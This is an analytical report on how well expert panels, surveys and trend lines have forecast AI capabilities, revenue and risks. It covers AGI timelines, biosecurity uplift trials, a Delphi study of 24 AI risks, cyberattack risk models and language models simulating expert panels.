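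The LEAP panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable commercial system that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, although the Forecasting Research Institute's heading gives it as the forecast. The experts therefore gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and interpolating between their answers puts the overall 50% date in the late 2050s.

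### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of LEAP, compares many forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

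Even Todd, who expected fast progress, greatly underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

*AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive timetable, still underestimated the largest AI company's revenue. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved more slowly than the scenario described, at about 70–90% of its pace.

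Todd's scoring is biased towards finding underestimates, because he scored the forecasts in October and many of them were for the end of 2026. When a quantity mostly rises, an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not yet that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high, but it was still unresolved. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included some successes, such as most forecasters' correct expectation that there would be little effect on GDP or employment by then.

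Researchers scored the forecasts in the AI Digest survey and the 2022 tournament after the deadlines. Both sets also included underestimates, so early scoring cannot explain the whole pattern of underestimation.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, also checked her forecasts early. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing five others. In August she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, as she explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

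Her probabilities look better than that suggests. They imply that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story-based game. Writing a publishable mathematics paper was ambiguous, because AI had proved new results but might not have been able to write them up well. Three or four tasks after seven months is close to what her probabilities implied. The errors were uneven, as AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but still far from being able to plan a wedding.

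Forecasts about companies and governments tend to fail in the opposite way, by expecting events too soon. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it records 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions were most accurate about what companies would do with AI and least accurate about investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses came true later. For example, the 2018 report predicted that access to Asian chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade dispute. The 2019 report graded this a miss, but chips were central to the dispute by 2022. The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish their reasons so that others can dispute the grades.

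Panels have mostly underestimated AI systems' capabilities and revenue, but they have sometimes overestimated how quickly the public or governments respond.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Much larger groups of AI researchers have given dates for human-level AI. Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The questions have stayed nearly the same, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes, so the answers can show how opinion has changed. The main question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the year by which researchers thought this had a 50%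 chance of happening:

| Year of survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can yet say whether 2042 is more accurate than 2061.

An earlier survey makes the trend look less steady. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median 50% date of around 2040–2050, close to the latest AI Impacts result. They surveyed different people and asked about a less demanding milestone, machines that could do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. Changing the sample or the definition can therefore move the median about as much as years of progress have.

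The AI Impacts surveys show how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. In the 2024 survey, other researchers estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

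Sarma and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents were asked when automation would become possible, not when employers would adopt it, and the survey paper says the reason for the gap is unclear. Researchers may imagine something different when they think about an occupation such as surgery than about a list of tasks.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Researchers give later dates when they are shown a year and asked for the probability than when they are shown a probability and asked for the year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this difference in framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, about as much as they changed between 2022 and 2023.

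Analysts' choices also affect the headline date. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2150. Analysts then fit a curve through each researcher's three points and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. For example, if three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the combined forecast is 35% if analysts take the mean and 10% if they take the median.

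The sample may also make the forecast dates later. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded. The organisers drew their sample from conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so it probably included too few people who had seen the newest systems.

One of the survey's narrower forecasts has already proved far too late. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, the same month the survey appeared, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. His own forecast had also been far too low, giving a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems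 with known answers and finding something new.

### Would extending the trend have worked better?

The obvious alternative to a panel is to extrapolate a trend line, but analysts have to choose which data to fit it to, and different choices can give very different forecasts.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. A straight line fits such a curve badly. One solution is to convert each score, *s*, into log-odds:

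ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The usual S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on this scale. Near the bottom of the scale, equal distances represent roughly equal multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Todd says he didn't appreciate this in his early forecasts and treated small gains at low scores as unimportant.

FrontierMath shows both the promise and the problem. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster could have estimated the score for September 2026 by assuming that the previous year's rate of progress would continue for nine months. The starting point could have been either the 2% that AI scored before o3 or the 24% that it scored afterwards:

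| Score taken as the starting point in late 2024 | Forecast from a straight line | Forecast from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The true score was 94%. All four forecasts were too low, but even the lowest was well above the 32% that Todd had predicted for the end of the year. Extending any of these trends would have given a better forecast than most of the panel's. But the comparison favours the trend lines, because they use the score from December 2025 and Todd made his forecast four months earlier. It was also clear only in hindsight that a log-odds line starting from 2% would come closest.

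Extrapolating the trend would not have been enough to predict revenue. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

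Trends are also hard to find for AI because benchmarks soon become too easy. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. By the time a benchmark has enough results to show a clear trend, it may not be able to measure much further progress.

### Why forecasters were too low

The best-supported explanation is that forecasters underestimated growth, often because they gave too much weight to earlier rates. Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one, and the newer one continued.

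Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected AI spending to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI did, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Superforecasters expected growth of 6–11% a year and experts 6–20%, while Epoch AI used a range of 34–91%. Over three years, spending would grow to 1.2 to 1.4 times its starting level at the superforecasters' rates, and 2.4 to 7 times at Epoch AI's. Superforecasters and experts also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did. Forecasters who expect slower growth in these inputs will naturally expect less capable AI systems.

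Scarce data explains less of the error. A forecaster with only two or three past scores has good reason to give a wide range, but no reason to centre it too low. Scarce data would therefore produce large errors in both directions, whereas most of the errors on capabilities were underestimates. It may still contribute indirectly, if forecasters who lack a clear trend assume that little will change.

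There is some evidence that panels update slowly. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point. These changes are small for a period in which AI exceeded many of the panel's forecasts, but nobody knows how large they should have been, because a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that AI will change society more.

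The 50% date in the AI Impacts surveys also became earlier in all three revisions. If researchers had taken full account of the evidence each time, each revision would have been as likely to be later as earlier. All three would then have moved in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that researchers were slow to update.

Unclear questions caused some errors, but they don't explain the main pattern. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey may have confused annualised revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a year, with total sales in 2025. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two used the total and the rest didn't make clear which they used. Others based their SWE-bench forecasts on an outdated score of 55%, which should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was too high.

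Organisers can sometimes deal with vague concepts by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP's AGI question depends on a vote by the panel's own members. Both questions will have clear answers, but forecasters have to predict people's opinions as well as the technology.

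Raising every forecast to correct for past errors would be risky. Most of the underestimates come from one period of rapid growth in AI spending and capabilities, so they don't show whether forecasts would still be too low if that growth slowed. Raising every forecast would also have made those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern less accurate.

Panels could instead start from an explicit trend. For each question, the organisers would show past scores on an ordinary scale and a log-odds scale, along with a few simple extrapolations. Panel members would then give their own forecasts and explain any differences from the extrapolations. After a year, the organisers could compare the accuracy of the panel's median with that of each extrapolation to see whether the experts' adjustments made the forecasts better or worse.

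## What can panels say about AI risks when there is no trend to extend?

People who forecast benchmark scores usually have earlier scores to work from. Most of the harms people fear from AI have never happened, so forecasters have no such series to extend. There is no record, for instance, of anyone starting an epidemic with an AI system's help. Panels still put probabilities on such events, and two surveys about biological risk included intermediate steps that researchers could soon check.

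### A virology test and a conditional forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

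The participants also made conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another has happened. The organisers described 13 abilities that AI systems might acquire and asked how each would change the risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate of the risk rose to 1.5% if AI systems could do this.

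Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared AI systems with the teams, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

The low overall risk and the late date fit together. If *E* is the epidemic and *C* is AI matching the top team, the overall risk has to be an average of the risks with and without *C*:

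P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*E* given not *C*)

An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given *C* cannot consistently put the chance of *C* above 20%, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If she thinks the risk without *C* is 0.2%, her chance of *C* must be about 8%. The published figures are medians, so perhaps no single expert gave both. Once *C* has happened, an expert who stands by her conditional forecast should raise her estimate fivefold, to 1.5%.

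An expert may see a high test score as a sign of other AI abilities that could contribute to an epidemic, such as guiding a beginner through an experiment, rather than as a cause in itself. If AI passes the test without those abilities, 1.5% may be too high even though the condition is met.

Conditional forecasts can also compare policies. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, presents this as encouraging. The difference of 0.85 percentage points equals at least 850 expected deaths a year. But a country that passes a screening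 law may also be taking other precautions, and the experts may have included those in their estimates.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

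The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to distinguish between no benefit and a substantial one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

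Results for individual tasks suggest that AI helped a little. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

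### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted both success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians. The last column divides the second rate by the first:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
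| **Virologists** | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **All 77 forecasters** | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with AI. At that rate, about 21 people with AI would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. The forecasters were probably also wrong about how much difference AI makes, but the trial doesn't rule out the ratio of 2.3, which lies within the confidence interval.

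Virologists were furthest off on both rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Their main mistake was overestimating what novices could do in general, perhaps because people who use a technique every week forget how hard it was to learn. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

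The trial's organisers were also too optimistic. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial turned out too small.

### High test scores and little practical help

The two surveys erred in opposite directions. AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than experts expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters expected. The model o3 had matched the top team, the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold. The trial's participants could use o3, yet it did not noticeably help these beginners complete the work.

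Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

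The trial supports the fairly narrow conclusion that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete this work in eight weeks. Newer models, longer practice or better training in using AI could produce a different result, and an experienced biologist might gain more than a beginner. The organisers also made parts of the work easier than they would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some tasks.

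Newer experiments have mostly tested written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported in 2026 that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on eight biology benchmarks, though less accurate than the AI systems alone. In a test by Anthropic the same year, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 on written virology plans with AI and 0.37 without it. These are large gains, but they don't show whether people could carry out the plans. A panel would learn more from a new laboratory trial with current models and some experienced participants than from another written test.

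### How forecasters responded

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The o3 result was already public by then, so forecasters who agreed with the July 2025 panel's conditional forecast should have said about 1.5%. Most of them may not have been on that panel, and some may not have known about the result or thought it important. Still, the conditional forecast poorly predicted what a similar panel would believe once the condition had been met.

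Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, and their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the risk. That seems reasonable, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to release the virus.

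The median forecaster expected a repeat of the trial to show a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Anyone who reran the trial could check those figures. The outbreak forecasts are much harder to check, because even if the annual risk were 1.5%, there would be an 86% chance of ten years without an outbreak.

### Rating 24 risks at once

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of dangers, with 24 categories of risk that include discrimination, fraud, unemployment and weapons. It reports a three-round Delphi exercise held with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025.

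For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five categories with the highest average severity:

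| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

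Under business as usual, the average was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it remained above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, power cuts across several countries, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far less than rich countries usually assume when they set safety rules. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They consider some imprecision unavoidable when one scale must cover 24 risks.

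This breadth makes the percentages hard to interpret. One expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of money. An expert who added up losses over the five years would reach the $100 billion threshold at $20 billion a year. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing because some damage already exceeded the lower figure. They left the level below unchanged, so a $50 billion loss now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

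It is also unclear what the experts were comparing the harm with. One panel member asked whether they should estimate all the harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them receive transplants. Judging its harm requires knowing how those patients would fare under the most likely alternative. A reader later raised a similar objection, asking how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every cause and not just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may simply have become part of activities that were already risky. The survey can't show whether this is so, because it included no question about the risk without AI.

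The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, announced that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. But the survey did not ask for an overall probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high one from the 18 figures. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe. The categories overlap, however. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under dangerous capabilities and weapons, and perhaps under competition and governance failures too. If the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would equal that of the largest, 21.5%. The panel's answers are consistent with either figure.

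### Who answered and how their answers changed

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a danger may well think it more serious than others do. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and targeted outreach.

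Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They reply that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This argument supports the ranking better than it supports the percentages. The ranking also depends on who is asked and how. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, but 20th by severity.

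The percentages are means, and a worried minority can raise a mean well above the median. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, so some of their means may describe few experts' views. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

Those data could also show how much opinions changed between rounds, which the main article does not report for the severity estimates. In later rounds, the survey filled in experts' earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, so a fair comparison should use only those 214 experts' answers.

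Saeri and colleagues respond to the concern that the estimates are too high by saying they are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. That is loose agreement, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet that standard. The platform question they cite also has a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

MIT Sloan, the business school where other members of the team work, described the risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds. The paper bases this comparison partly on guidelines for dams. Engineers can estimate a dam's risk partly from records of floods and earlier failures, but no comparable records exist for most of these AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

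### How the ratings could be checked

The forecasts run until September 2030. The panel gave 18 risks a probability above 10% and six others a probability above 5%. Taken literally, these probabilities imply that an average of at least 2.1 of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by then (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05). But the forecasts might still have been reasonable if none did, because overlapping risks tend to occur together or not at all. It may also be unclear which set of forecasts to score, because the world will probably not match either scenario exactly.

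The lower levels of harm offer a better test. Experts also gave probabilities for "substantial" harm (which includes 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million), which should be far more common than catastrophe. An independent team could classify the harm from each of the 24 risks every year, using rules written in advance for deciding when AI was responsible. If the panel's probabilities for substantial harm proved badly wrong, there would be less reason to trust its probabilities for catastrophe.

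### From a benchmark score to a probability of harm

Another approach is to divide a scenario into steps and ask how AI would affect each one. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this for criminals who attack a large company. The expected damage per year is

*N* × *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *D*

where *N* is the number of criminal groups, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. The three probabilities are those of getting in through a deceptive email, creating and deploying malware, and then achieving the group's aim, such as stealing money. Each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

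The researchers elicited estimates only for *p*₂, the malware step. Professional forecasters had put it at 25% without AI. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, the benchmark of hacking problems. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest task an AI system could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that system's help. They followed the IDEA protocol, with the discussion split between two groups.

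The experts estimated that AI systems available at the time would raise the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that one able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. But the two groups reached very different conclusions, as the averages of their final answers on four of the tasks show:

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
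| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a system this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition problems are too neat to show much about real malware, which involves many connected difficulties. As in Khodyakov and colleagues' experiment with healthcare panels, discussion increased agreement within each group but not between the groups. A single panel would probably have missed this disagreement over how much test scores show about practical work, the same issue that the laboratory trial exposed.

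The estimates are weak evidence. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and two of those were excluded for misunderstanding what was asked, so the last row of the table rests on three people in Group A and two in Group B. The experts had only 15 minutes per task, and some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty encouraged them to raise their estimate each time. They also made different assumptions about how well the company defended itself and whether the AI could solve a task reliably or just once.

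### How errors compound

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, *p*₁ is 30%, *p*₃ is 40%, and each successful attack costs $10 million. With the original 25% for *p*₂, the expected damage is $30 million a year. Group B's 33% gives about $40 million and Group A's 58% gives about $70 million. Disagreement about one step makes Group A's figure about three-quarters higher than Group B's, and the other five numbers are uncertain too.

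If all six numbers are 50% too high, the product is about 11 times too high (1.5⁶). If each number is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power √6). A panel that is too impressed by AI in general could easily make all six errors in the same direction, and the product would then be wrong by a factor of 64 (2⁶).

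Multiplying averages can also mislead when success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be strong, giving criminals a 60% chance at each of three steps, or weak, giving them 20%. The average for each step is 40%, and 0.4³ is 6.4%. But the true chance of completing all three is the average of 0.6³ and 0.2³, or 11.2%. Criminals who have passed the first step probably have the strong system, so multiplying gives the right answer only if experts raise their estimates for the later steps to reflect this.

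*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, notes that most current models assume the steps they model are independent. The paper says this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every connection takes a lot of work, since six quantities have 15 pairs and ten have 45.

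*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version of the method. Experts again use the IDEA protocol, this time to give a best estimate and a range for each quantity at several levels of AI capability. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines the values, which shows how uncertain the result is. If the quantities rise and fall together but the computer draws them independently, the final range will usually be too narrow.

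Breaking a risk into steps still has an advantage over asking for one overall probability, because researchers can replace an opinion about a step with a measurement when one becomes available. For example, a model of biological attacks could use the laboratory trial's results for the step in which a novice tries to make a virus.

### Finding people who can answer

The workshop participants said specialists in a particular kind of harm are scarce, and few of them also know enough about AI. They thought only people with both kinds of knowledge could give meaningful estimates. The biosecurity surveys illustrate the problem. In the July 2025 panel, 27 of the 46 experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but most participants were wrong by years about when AI would match virologists. The virologists in the later survey knew the laboratory techniques but not how well beginners would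 cope with them.

Panels on biological risks need an especially wide mix of experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends including biosecurity experts to judge how far benchmark results carry over to real work, specialists in biological weapons to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners to judge whether existing barriers would stop it. Cybersecurity panels can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, but panels on biological risks have almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from.

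Organisers could ask each expert only about the steps of a scenario they know, but then nobody would be responsible for judging how the steps affect one another, so the specialists would have to discuss the whole scenario before giving their separate estimates. Some researchers are also trying language models as substitutes for scarce experts.

Jackson and colleagues describe some problems that more experts would not solve. Incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. As criminals adopt AI routinely, their success rate without it will also become harder to estimate. Defenders change their methods too, so a model of one attack can soon be out of date. A total from a few scenarios leaves out all the others, so it is better treated as a minimum.

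The usual test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the catastrophes that would provide the test. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a model and seeing how much the result changes when an uncertain number changes. They also recommend building several models and comparing which precautions each one supports, since different models can support the same precautions even when their estimates of the total damage differ. In the invented cyber example, training that halved the success rate of deceptive emails would prevent about $20 million of damage a year by Group B's estimate and $35 million by Group A's. If the training cost $10 million, the company could go ahead without deciding which group was right.

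## Can language models stand in for the experts?

Few people know enough about both AI and a particular kind of harm to judge the risk, and getting them together is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. AI can change a lot in that time, as the LEAP panel found when new results overtook some of its forecasts within weeks. Regulators are also asking for more of this work. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define those methods.

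Researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to search for signals, play the members of a Delphi panel, and make forecasts directly.

### Finding signals in large bodies of text

Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, describe two tools they built at the Innovation Observatory, Britain's health scanning centre. The first, SCANAR, runs a list of searches on Google News, removes duplicate articles and ranks the rest. The second, AIDOC, helps people sort the results. A person marks at least three relevant documents, and AIDOC moves the unread documents closest in meaning to the top of the list. The person checks those, marks any relevant ones, and repeats the process.

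In tests, scanners using AIDOC could in theory have found 95% of the relevant documents while reading about 65% fewer documents overall. But in a real scan, nobody knows when they have reached 95%. With a rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction fell to about 20%. In a scan of 10,000 documents, scanners would read about 8,000 instead of 3,500.

Ranking by similarity could also make weak signals easier to miss. The documents least like the known examples rank lowest, so the missing 5% may include some of the most novel developments. SCANAR has a related bias because it favours articles that Google ranks highly and, among those, articles that match several searches.

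Software also can't find what nobody has published. *WISDOM* (2024) describes a program that looks for weak signals in research papers and was tested on underwater sensing. The program used only papers in English and cannot detect projects that companies keep secret. Experts can supply information that is not yet online, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*.

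### How a simulated Delphi panel works

In Scalable Delphi, language models play both the experts and the organiser. The researchers write a question and a package of evidence, then create five simulated experts by giving the same model five descriptions. For questions about cyberattacks, the experts were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each description includes the expert's approach to problems. The malware analyst, for example, reasons from technical details.

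Each simulated expert separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator then summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points of agreement and disagreement. As in an ordinary Delphi exercise, the simulated experts see this anonymous summary and revise their estimates. The researchers usually take the mean or median of the final estimates.

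Lorenz and Fritz first tested the estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI system's success rate, showed the panel the other systems' rates, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table gives results for panels using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates | Average error | Error from guessing the other systems' mean |
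|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 and 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 and 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 and 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

These estimates are accurate, but the test used only one round, so it doesn't show whether the Delphi feedback helped. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the names of the AI systems. When the researchers hid the names, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym were negative. The largest error on CyberGym came when the panel had to estimate the performance of a system better than any it had seen, as anyone forecasting the next generation of AI must do.

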